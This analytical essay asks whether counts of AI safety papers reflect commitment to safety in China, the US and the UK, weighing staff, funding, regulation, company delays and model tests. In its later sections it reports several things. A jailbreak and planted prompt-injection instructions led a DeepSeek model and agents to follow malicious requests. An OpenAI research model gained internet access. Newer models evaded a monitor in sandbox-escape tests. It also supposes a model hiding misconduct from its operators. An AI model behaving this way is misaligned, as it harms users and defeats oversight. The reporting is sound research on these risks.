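Country A publishes 100 papers to Country B's 60, but Country B does about three times as much work that reaches users. The last row undervalues unused papers, because a developer may adopt a method years later and researchers learn from one another in the meantime. It is still closer than the paper count to what another government needs to know about how developers will behave.

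China probably resembles Country A more than the United States does. China's frontier safety papers come mostly from universities, while the largest American developers have published substantial safety work outside journals for years. If that resemblance holds, a fuller count of safety work would widen the American lead in ETO's totals. Nobody has measured how often American developers use academic methods either, so this is a judgement about the error's likely direction, not an estimate of its size.

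Publication counts can also mislead in different directions over time. Until September 2026, China's safety papers were multiplying while its companies disclosed very little, so an analyst who used only the publication count could have been too optimistic about Chinese developers in 2025. During the autumn of 2026 the companies improved faster than the papers could show, and the analyst could have been too slow to notice.

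Staff numbers roughly limit how much safety work Chinese companies could be hiding. At CMLKevin and Sun's estimate of 5 to 10 people per company, the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's review would have 45 to 90 people working on alignment and harm reduction. Content reviewers, security engineers and outside testers would add to that total, but if the estimate is roughly right, those companies are unlikely to be hiding a large programme of research on severe risks.

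## Do researchers and money move with the papers?

The best argument for reading paper counts as a sign of commitment also depends on staff and budgets. A researcher can write a paper on a fashionable subject in a few months, but a student who specialises in AI safety spends years on it and gives up other careers. A university that creates a permanent post in safety can't use it for another subject. If people and budgets moved into safety as the number of papers grew, the papers would reflect real sacrifices, and analysts could use the count as a convenient indicator of them.

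Fashion can influence hiring too, because universities like to hire in popular subjects, but somebody has still paid for a post that may outlast the fashion. In the earlier example of 100 countries, news of new safety funding was much stronger evidence of commitment than a rise in papers. Once an analyst knew about the money, the papers would add nothing, because they were equally likely to rise in any country with new money, whether or not it was committed. The value of this evidence therefore depends on whether analysts can find the researchers and the money without relying on the papers.

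### Concordia's list of research groups

Concordia AI's list of key safety research groups had 13 groups in October 2023, 11 in spring 2024 and 28 in July 2026. As *The State of AI Safety in China* explains, the list shrank in 2024 because Concordia had set a much higher bar for inclusion. It removed five groups with too few recent papers, merged two Tsinghua groups whose relevant work had the same leader, and added four new ones. Concordia also said that more Chinese groups were becoming interested in safety, so the drop doesn't mean that researchers were leaving the field.

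An analyst who cites the number of key groups to confirm a rise in papers is counting the same papers twice. To make the list in 2024, a group needed a senior author on at least three papers in Concordia's own dataset, which also produced the monthly counts. Suppose 30 professors each supervise two safety papers a year, which makes 60 papers and no key groups. If each professor supervises one more, perhaps because AI tools speed up the writing, the totals rise to 90 papers and 30 key groups, although no university has hired anyone.

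The rule for counting key groups may have changed again by 2026. EconoTimes reports 28 groups without stating the rule. Concordia's averages imply about 130 papers in the 13 months behind the 2024 list, or 12 per key group. If the monthly count rose steadily from 36 to 57, the total for the year to spring 2026 would be about 550, or 20 per group. Concordia may have raised the threshold, or much of the growth may have come from groups already on the list and from people who publish too little to qualify. In either case, the list can't show how many people work on safety.

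The list shows where the researchers work. Universities host 20 of the 28 groups, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten. A tenth of April's 57 papers would be about 6, as many as Concordia found in all of China in an average month of mid-2023. The list also names the groups, so an analyst can look up when each group hired its members and who funds it.

The Shanghai laboratory is probably the closest link between the publication count and state money, because the government backs it. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a memo on Chinese equivalents of AI safety institutes, notes that safety isn't the laboratory's stated focus. Its main aims are to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. The government could increase the laboratory's budget for those reasons alone, and some of the extra researchers would still write about safety.

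Counts of groups also depend heavily on who is counting. *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety*, a sceptical 2023 LessWrong post, found only one group in China doing technical alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Concordia listed 13 safety groups that year. The post was based on a search of Chinese forums linked to the Western AI safety movement, so it could easily have missed university laboratories with no connection to that movement.

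### New posts and renamed teams

Job advertisements are better evidence, since an employer must pay its hires whether or not they publish. The clearest Chinese example comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relays a report in the state-backed newspaper The Paper about a new safety and alignment department at Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit. According to The Paper, no other frontier laboratory in China had such a department. The new department's work covers the safety of AI agents and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

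Seed advertised 10 research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). It also promised the safety team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models.

The business journalist 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*, reported that ByteDance would staff the new department partly by moving in its Responsible AI team and some of its Chat team. The Responsible AI team had been on Concordia's list since 2024. Moving it puts more people in a safety department without necessarily adding anyone to safety work. Filling the 10 advertised posts would add people, and would at least double ByteDance's safety workforce if the rough estimate of 5 to 10 alignment and harm-reduction staff at each main Chinese developer holds for ByteDance.

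ByteDance's promise of computing power for safety researchers may be stronger evidence of commitment than the jobs it is advertising. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how China's AI sector is working around a shortage of computing power. When processors are scarce, giving some to safety researchers leaves fewer for building more capable models. ByteDance would therefore be making a sacrifice if it kept its promise, but so far the promise is only a line in a recruitment post that doesn't state an amount.

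ByteDance's reasons are partly commercial. Seed's recruitment post described safety and alignment as core capabilities that will determine whether models can be deployed at scale. If safety is a condition for selling agents, spending on it is weaker evidence that the company would accept a loss for safety. But when competition gets tougher, a company is less likely to cut spending that helps it sell its products.

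An analyst counting new safety departments would also have to be careful with names. Two months earlier, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a different ByteDance department, placed alongside Seed in the company's structure. The word "safety" in the department's name could cover much of what the Chinese word *anquan* covers, including data security, so its job descriptions would be more informative than its name.

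In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, pledged to allocate resources to dedicated safety teams. The pledge wasn't binding, but Concordia AI reported that the state think tank CAICT asked the companies to describe the structure of their safety teams by the following March. If The Paper is right about ByteDance, no Chinese frontier laboratory set up a separate safety department for almost two years after the pledge. Some may have kept safety teams inside other departments, which would satisfy the pledge's wording. AsiaOne calls ByteDance's announcement a rare public disclosure, so competitors may also have hired safety staff without announcing it.

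Outside the companies, the evidence is mostly single examples. The host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026. At Fudan University, assistant professor Dai Jiarun co-founded the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab. Years earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI advertised for researchers with experience in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. These examples show that China has places to do safety work. Establishing a trend would require yearly counts of safety vacancies and of all AI vacancies, in both China and the United States.

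### A safety institute without its own laboratory

Eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. They described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. The founding members were:

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation |
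| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Government-affiliated think tanks | CAICT, China Center for Information Industry Development |

In Chinese, the association calls itself a research network for AI "development and safety", in that order.

In the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the China AI Safety and Development Association as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself, although CAICT and the two AI laboratories among its members do some testing. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. The launch therefore gave existing experts a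 new platform but added few visible resources. Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also had groups on Concordia's 2024 list, so their membership adds little independent evidence to the publication counts.

A coalition isn't necessarily a sign of indifference. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and Singer and colleagues note that the Chinese association focuses more on catastrophic risks than many recent institutes do. They think forming a coalition spared the government from choosing one institution to lead on AI safety. They found it harder to explain the inclusion of the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection to AI. It may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for economic development.

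Singer and colleagues judge that several of the association's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backs it mainly to take part in global discussions. A government with that aim and no concern about safety could have supported the same association. The association's existence is therefore much better evidence of what its founders believe than of what the government would give up for safety.

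They suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would be an early test of how seriously senior leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks and that the association hosted the conference's first plenary on safety. This gave the experts more visibility, but holding a plenary session requires very little commitment.

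A change at TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, may turn out to matter more, because standards can push companies to spend money on testing and the association has no evident power to do that. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group solely for AI safety, which it had previously left mainly to a group that also covered quantum computing. AI Safety in China reported that the chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the group's idea of safety may be as broad as anquan.

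### State grants and institute budgets

Chinese state spending on AI safety is hard to measure. EconoTimes notes a lack of targeted funding figures, and the grants that can be traced are mostly those acknowledged in papers, such as the FLAMES benchmark paper. An acknowledgement doesn't show that officials wanted safety research, because a broad programme can fund it alongside other work. Grants that haven't led to a paper also leave no acknowledgement to find. A grant announcement that named AI safety and stated an amount would be much better evidence.

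New public money for AI may include some for safety. In March 2025 China's economic planning agency announced a venture fund for emerging technologies. Concordia AI expected the fund to focus mainly on development but thought it might also invest some money in safety.

Some Chinese scientists want the government and companies to commit to spending a fixed amount on safety research. Concordia found that experts were discussing minimum funding levels in late 2023 and early 2024. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of the association's best-known figures, joined Western scientists in a 2024 *Science* article urging large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their support shows what two influential people thought China and other countries should spend, but it doesn't show that anyone had agreed to spend that much.

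Britain and the United States have been more open about their institutes' funding. The British government gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 budget. The sums cover different periods, and both institutes have since changed their names, so the figures are a poor guide to current spending. They still suggest that paper counts may not reflect government funding. The British institute started with more than ten times what Congress allowed the American one for 2024, yet ETO credits American institutions with nearly five times as many safety papers as British ones for 2019–2024.

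Publication counts aren't a fair test of what the institutes' money bought, because much of their work never appears as papers and American researchers have many other sources of funding. Still, heavy government spending on safety doesn't always put a country at the top of the publication counts, and researchers can publish many papers without much help from a government institute.

### Why independent researchers have so little money

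Independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", according to Nick Corvino, who wrote about them for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026. As EconoTimes summarises his essay, the work receives little philanthropy and offers few full-time jobs outside established institutions. Commercial safety providers can only do what customers will pay for, which probably rules out much research on catastrophic risks.

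Chinese law makes foreign money difficult to use. To run or finance activities in China, a foreign non-profit has to register an office there or file a temporary project through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts for the project. An American foundation may manage this with a university as its partner, but a researcher without an institution would find it much harder to receive a grant.

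Domestic charity has also developed within tight limits. Corvino traces the modern sector's growth to the years after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. China passed its Charity Law in 2016, and a 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino argues that the rules and the funding structure both favour work inside established institutions. The 2023 LessWrong post fits his account, as it said that the founder of China's only technical alignment group was paying for everything personally and hadn't been able to navigate Western non-profit funding.

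Yet Chinese donors do have money. A study by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data estimated that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, more than three-quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or about $2 billion. If 1% of the research donations went to AI safety, independent groups and universities could be sharing about $20 million a year. But the study has no separate category for AI safety, so we can't tell from the published total whether any of the money went there.

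"Basically no money" probably doesn't describe every independent organisation, either. Concordia AI has had enough money to publish a regular newsletter and an annual report and, in July 2026, to launch the second version of a platform that monitors frontier AI risks.

American researchers can turn to much richer donors. Over several years, Coefficient Giving gave $100 million or more to ETO's parent center alone, about a twentieth of what Chinese donors gave to all scientific research in 2023. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* advertised jobs at Coefficient Giving for grantmakers with a background in China. Some of Coefficient Giving's future grants may therefore concern China, but the advertisement doesn't show that they would go to researchers there.

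These donations are good evidence that some wealthy Americans care about AI safety, but very weak evidence about whether the US government does. A lack of donations in China is equally weak evidence about the Chinese government, which can fund safety research through universities and state laboratories. Independent money is still useful because a researcher who relies on neither the government nor an AI company is freer to criticise both.

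Dedicated safety funding doesn't closely track the number of papers, even where that funding is plentiful, since most of the growth the LessWrong conference survey found came from papers with no known ties to safety funders.

### What a share of AI spending would add

The table sets out how far the evidence on China goes without the papers.

| Possible change | Evidence other than papers | Missing figures |
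|---|---|---|
| Companies employ more safety staff | ByteDance's new department and 10 advertised posts | Net hiring at ByteDance and its competitors |
| The state gives safety more official standing | TC260's working group; the association, if its claim of government backing is right | Their staff and budgets |
| Universities employ more safety researchers | A few laboratories and old job advertisements | Posts created each year |
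| The state funds more safety research | Very little | Grants that name AI safety, with amounts |
| Donors give more to safety | None, since the donation totals cover all research | Donations for AI safety |

Only the first two changes have much independent support. Growth in university staff and state grants is plausible, since someone must employ the researchers who write the papers, but it is largely inferred from the papers themselves. Professors could have moved to safety from other subjects on their existing salaries.

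The best-documented changes also came too late to explain the start of the rise. Concordia's monthly average had already more than doubled by spring 2024, before the company pledge, the association, TC260's working group or ByteDance's department. University grants may have contributed earlier, but nobody has dated them and added them up. The growing body of research could also have led to some of these changes, by helping Chinese experts persuade officials and companies that safety deserved its own institutions.

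A better measure would be the share of a country's or company's AI spending that goes to safety. Total safety spending, like the total number of papers, would mostly reflect the size of the AI industry. The share reflects a choice to spend money on safety that could have gone to capability.

It would also count computing power, which a staff list leaves out. A developer might spend 20 billion yuan a year on AI, half of it on computing. Ten safety researchers at 2 million yuan each would cost 20 million yuan, or 0.1% of the budget. If the company also gave them 2% of its computing power, worth 200 million yuan, safety's share would rise to 1.1%. Keeping a promise of computing power like ByteDance's could therefore cost a company far more than its safety researchers' salaries.

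A Chinese company could raise its share by classing political content filters as safety, and an American company could do the same with ordinary product testing. If governments rewarded a high share, it would soon become a less reliable measure, an example of Goodhart's law. A national figure would also combine the choices of ministries, universities and companies, which have different aims. Publishing each company's share, with a list of what it includes, would be more useful, especially for seeing how the share changes when a competitor is about to overtake the company. That is when the company has the strongest reason to move processors from safety research to other work.

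## Do countries with more safety papers act more cautiously?

If paper counts were a good guide to commitment, the countries that publish the most on AI safety would be the most willing to regulate developers and hold back risky models, and their models would behave better. The table compares ETO's counts for 2019–2024 with more recent conduct in China, the United States and the United Kingdom.

| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
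|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 6,772 | 11,829 | 2,471 |
| Safety share | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Binding rules | Security assessments, filings and content labels for public AI services; a broader law planned | State laws for large developers, including California's and Illinois's | No law specific to frontier models by the end of 2025 |
| Official statements | Warnings about loss of control, but no support for a slowdown | President opposes "any form of robust regulation" but accepts some "joint guardrails" with China | Hosted the 2023 safety summit; declined to sign the 2025 Paris summit's declaration |
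| Models delayed or restricted | Zhipu released GLM 5.3 in stages; Moonshot reduced Kimi's cyber abilities | Anthropic delayed training its next model; OpenAI paused work on its strongest models | No separate case, because London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company |
| Measured model behaviour | With a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests | American models complied with 8% in the same tests | Few British frontier models to test |

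The United States publishes the most safety papers and its models are the most resistant to misuse, but its president is openly hostile to regulation. China has the lowest share of safety papers and the most binding rules for AI services, although few of those rules deal with severe accidents.

### What Chinese officials require and what they warn about

China's binding rules mostly cover what AI services show the public. According to Lee, the internet regulator oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and labels on synthetic media. China also added a clause on AI to its revised Cybersecurity Law, which AI Safety in China took as a sign of continued policy attention. The rules for frontier models are less extensive. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that China doesn't require regular red teaming and relies mainly on researchers'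 ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

In September 2026 the standards body TC260 released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which covers loss of control and the use of AI to cause biological harm. In an interview with 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, AI Safety Connect co-founder Nicolas Miailhe called the framework a positive direction that needed further work. The framework is non-binding guidance. When the previous version came out, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explained that the regulator had been in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was keeping its influence through yearly updates to the framework.

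Naming a risk in the framework doesn't guarantee a remedy. The 2025 version warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only countermeasure it proposed was to better assess how security flaws spread from one model to another. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this countermeasure unsatisfying, but considered it a significant development that the framework acknowledged the risk.

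The planned law on the whole life cycle of AI could require more, and 张 (2026), *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, gives some idea of what it might contain. The essay, published in People's Daily on 1 December, called for linked safety requirements from a model's development to its retirement. High-risk systems would need special monitoring, audit records and a human backup, and some would have to meet conditions before entering the market. Its author heads a provincial academy of social sciences, so these are proposals and not a draft of the law. If the final law lets officials block a profitable model because it might escape control, and they do so, that will be much better evidence of commitment than the framework is.

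China's official warnings have become more serious. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). This was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically about AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina thought it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry that a model might pursue goals its makers never intended. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" is weak evidence of what he fears. Inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design, which might suggest that the leaders share this worry, but the People's Daily essay uses the same distinction and classes loss of control as a secondary risk, while listing hallucination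 among the inherent and application risks.

In mid-November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article on a possible "intelligence explosion", warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

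Earlier commentaries on *Qiushi*'s website explain why a warning need not lead to restraint. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 钟 (2026) wrote that loss of control was increasingly seen as a real risk, but that refusing to develop or use AI was certainly not the answer. Xi has compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) added that AI development stagnates without speed and is a gamble without stability.

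### Did China dismiss the risk or the proposal?

In September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry answered an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei had asked for a global slowdown, but he had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The ministry's response seems to contradict Xi's warning two months earlier, but it may have been aimed at these other positions rather than at the slowdown.

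The Chinese government would probably have rejected that proposal whether it was deeply worried about AI or not worried at all, so the ministry's reply is almost no evidence of its concern. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, reads the reply as a dispute about who sets the terms. The analyst Lian Jye Su made a similar point in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

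China's state media have also published calls for restraint. In a February 2026 interview with 人民日报 (2026), the country's main party newspaper, Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush. An English version ran under the headline "Better slow than sorry" in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The interview shows that a scientist can argue for slowing down in the party's own newspaper, but not that the leadership agrees.

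### Control against speed

Lee offers an explanation for this mixture of warnings and ambition. In the United States, people weigh safety against speed, arguing about how fast developers should build more capable models when their ability to test and restrain them is so poor. Chinese officials, on Lee's account, mainly weigh control against speed. They want AI to spread quickly through the economy, but they worry that it could weaken the party's command of information, data and social order.

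Lee's main evidence is an essay that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, and Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted that they included threats to the political regime. Political security came first in Chen's essay. He feared that hostile forces would use fake video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies, none of which requires slower development, were stronger party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology.

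Lee then sorts China's ministries by what they are responsible for. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator are on the side of control. The economic planning agency and the industry ministry are on the side of speed, because they carry out the "AI+" initiative, which aims for adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build computing centres and show that people are using AI. Lee acknowledges that the sides overlap, since the industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules and the internet regulator supervises TC260.

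The adoption targets are weaker evidence of recklessness than they look. A factory could help meet them with an older, well-tested model, so the targets don't require anyone to build a more dangerous one. But more agents in use means more harm if they fail, and an official judged on adoption has a reason to approve agents quickly.

China also has a smaller community concerned with frontier risks. Lee counts as part of it the science ministry, which helped to issue trial rules on ethics review, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a risk framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". Lee judges that this community has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. If so, the researchers who write many of China's frontier safety papers have little say over how fast China develops AI.

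The best reply to Lee is that the party's wish for control gives it a reason to prevent rogue AI, because a system that escapes its developers' control also escapes the state's. Thorbecke argues that Chinese officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if this threatens the party's power. The frontier-risk community may also be gaining influence within the control bureaucracy, since the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. And the *Qiushi* article appeared seven weeks after Lee's essay.

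Leaders who are confident they can control AI may prepare too little, because they have less reason to fund prevention. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggested that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

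These two accounts lead to different predictions about a model that is politically obedient, profitable and prone to hiding misconduct from its operators. A government concerned only with political control would probably allow the model until it caused trouble, while one concerned with safety would delay it. In the known Chinese cases, companies made the decision to hold a model back, so those cases don't settle which account is right.

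### The United States and Britain

In the July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, 钟 accused the United States of paying little attention to AI safety. By ETO's measure, safety makes up three times as large a share of AI research in the United States as in China. Both can be correct, because 钟 was criticising American policy and ETO counted researchers' work.

Several of President Trump's statements support the critics. In September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and before meeting Xi that month he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". This softens his opposition to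 regulation, but it commits him to very little because he gave no details.

American policy can also change much faster than American research. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This was one of the most important changes in American AI policy during those years, but no analyst could have predicted it from the number of safety papers the United States had published.

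State legislators have been more willing to regulate. Besides Illinois's audit law, California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These laws are evidence of commitment in two states with large economies, and several of the companies that would have to comply are based in California.

Britain's mismatch is the opposite of America's, since it publishes relatively few safety papers but has a well-funded state institute. Most of the models the institute tests are American, so the testing uses British money and staff but doesn't hold back much British technology. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on developers of the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris.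 British ministers have been more willing to fund the study of AI risks than to restrict companies, which is a real but limited commitment.

### What companies have held back

The clearest sacrifices in either leading country have come from companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

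Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is a good reason to doubt how much the delay protects the public, but a weaker reason to doubt Anthropic's commitment, because six weeks is a long time for a company whose competitors are still training.

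OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. Even a company that cared mainly about its reputation might have paused after such an incident, so the pause is weaker evidence of commitment to safety than a delay that no mistake had prompted. The lasting restrictions on training are stronger evidence than the pause.

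Thorbecke describes two comparable decisions in China. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its GLM 5.3 model in stages. This caution is valuable because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone who has them can try to strip out the safeguards. But a staged release can also be profitable, since customers who want the model early have to buy access from the developer.

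Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Moonshot's decision is probably better evidence of caution, because a model that is worse at finding and exploiting security flaws is less useful to legitimate security teams as well as to criminals. Thorbecke doesn't report how much ability Moonshot removed, so we don't know how much usefulness it gave up. Alibaba's decision is weaker evidence because a company that wants to charge for its best model would also keep it closed.

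None of these companies has stopped pursuing more powerful AI. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that keeping recursive self-improvement safe would require international cooperation, yet jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The company seems willing to take longer to release a model but not to give up the research that many safety researchers fear most.

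American companies adopted formal safety policies earlier than Chinese companies did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one. Nine are American companies or, like Google DeepMind, belong to one. The others are Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. No Chinese developer is on the list, although Zhipu had signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The list seems to predate DeepSeek's policy of autumn 2026. China had far more safety research than the Emirates, but an Emirati company was ahead of China's developers in publishing a safety policy.

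### How the models behave

Model tests avoid some of the problems with statements and announcements because they measure what developers have achieved. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is especially useful because Concordia also counts Chinese safety papers each month. The monitor's first edition, in late 2025, covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe. It tested each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards in four areas (cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control) and combined the results into a risk index.

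In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its monthly count of Chinese frontier safety papers had risen by more than half in under a year. The additional papers had not yet led to a measurable improvement in safety against loss of control, the danger that most worries many of the researchers who wrote them. The stagnation isn't specific to China, since Concordia's monitor covers several countries, and new methods can take a year or more to reach products.

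By August the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. An index of this kind can rise because developers become less cautious, but it also rises when models become more capable. If a new model can plan a much more damaging attack and refuses the same share of harmful requests as the old one, the risk is higher even though the developer worked just as hard on safeguards. Concordia also launched a second version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may account for some of the rise.

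In 2025, CAICT tested 15 Chinese coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Because of these tests, Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI withdrew his earlier conclusion that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed to hallucination.

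CAICT published poor results for Chinese companies, which is some evidence of official concern. But it left most of the results anonymous, which spares the companies embarrassment and makes it harder for customers to avoid the worst models. It also tested no foreign models, so its results can't show whether Chinese models are riskier than American ones.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models.

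The centre had an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, and the government's AI plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models. That may have affected which tests it chose and how it presented them, but a difference between 94% and 8% is too large to attribute to presentation. The tests covered only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, which has since released several newer models.

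American developers did better on both measures, and American researchers publish more safety papers, but the papers are a poor explanation for the difference. American institutions published 1.75 times as many safety papers as Chinese ones, while the DeepSeek model complied with malicious requests almost 12 times as often. DeepSeek's engineers could also read the American papers for free. The difference more likely reflects how much time and money each company spent on safeguards before release.

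A lead over DeepSeek doesn't make American models safe. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When its researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, newer models more often evaded a monitor that was shown only their actions.

### What three countries can show

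Three countries are too few to establish a correlation between papers and caution. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so even if caution had nothing to do with papers, the ranking by papers would match the ranking by caution one time in six.

The choice of measure makes a chance match even more likely:

| Measure | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety papers | United States | China | United Kingdom |
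| Safety share | United States | United Kingdom | China |
| Growth in safety papers, 2019–2024 | China | United Kingdom | United States |

These are three of the six possible rankings, so an analyst who ranked the countries by caution at random would have a 50% chance of matching one of them exactly. The ranking by share is the reverse of the ranking by growth, so people can find a count to support either praise or criticism of China.

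An analyst would need about 29 countries to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between safety papers and caution. Far fewer countries have companies that train frontier models, and most governments have never had to decide whether to delay one. The countries also differ in ways that could affect both papers and caution. For example, the United States has the most advanced developers, which gives its researchers more to study but also means its president has more to lose from regulation.

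A comparison of three countries can disprove the claim that more safety papers reliably mean a more cautious government, since that takes only one clear exception. The United States leads the world in safety papers, yet its president opposes robust regulation. There could still be a weak tendency across many countries for governments to be more cautious where more safety papers are published.

The exceptions are also less puzzling once we separate the commitments of different groups within a country. American safety papers come from universities and companies, and the president doesn't control what they study or, for the most part, what they publish. Anthropic's delay is evidence about the company, not about the administration, which wants to go faster. In China, university researchers write most of the papers, the central government sets the adoption targets, and two companies made the decisions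 about GLM and Kimi. Britain's institute reflects a choice by ministers, while the country's paper count depends on the size and interests of its universities.

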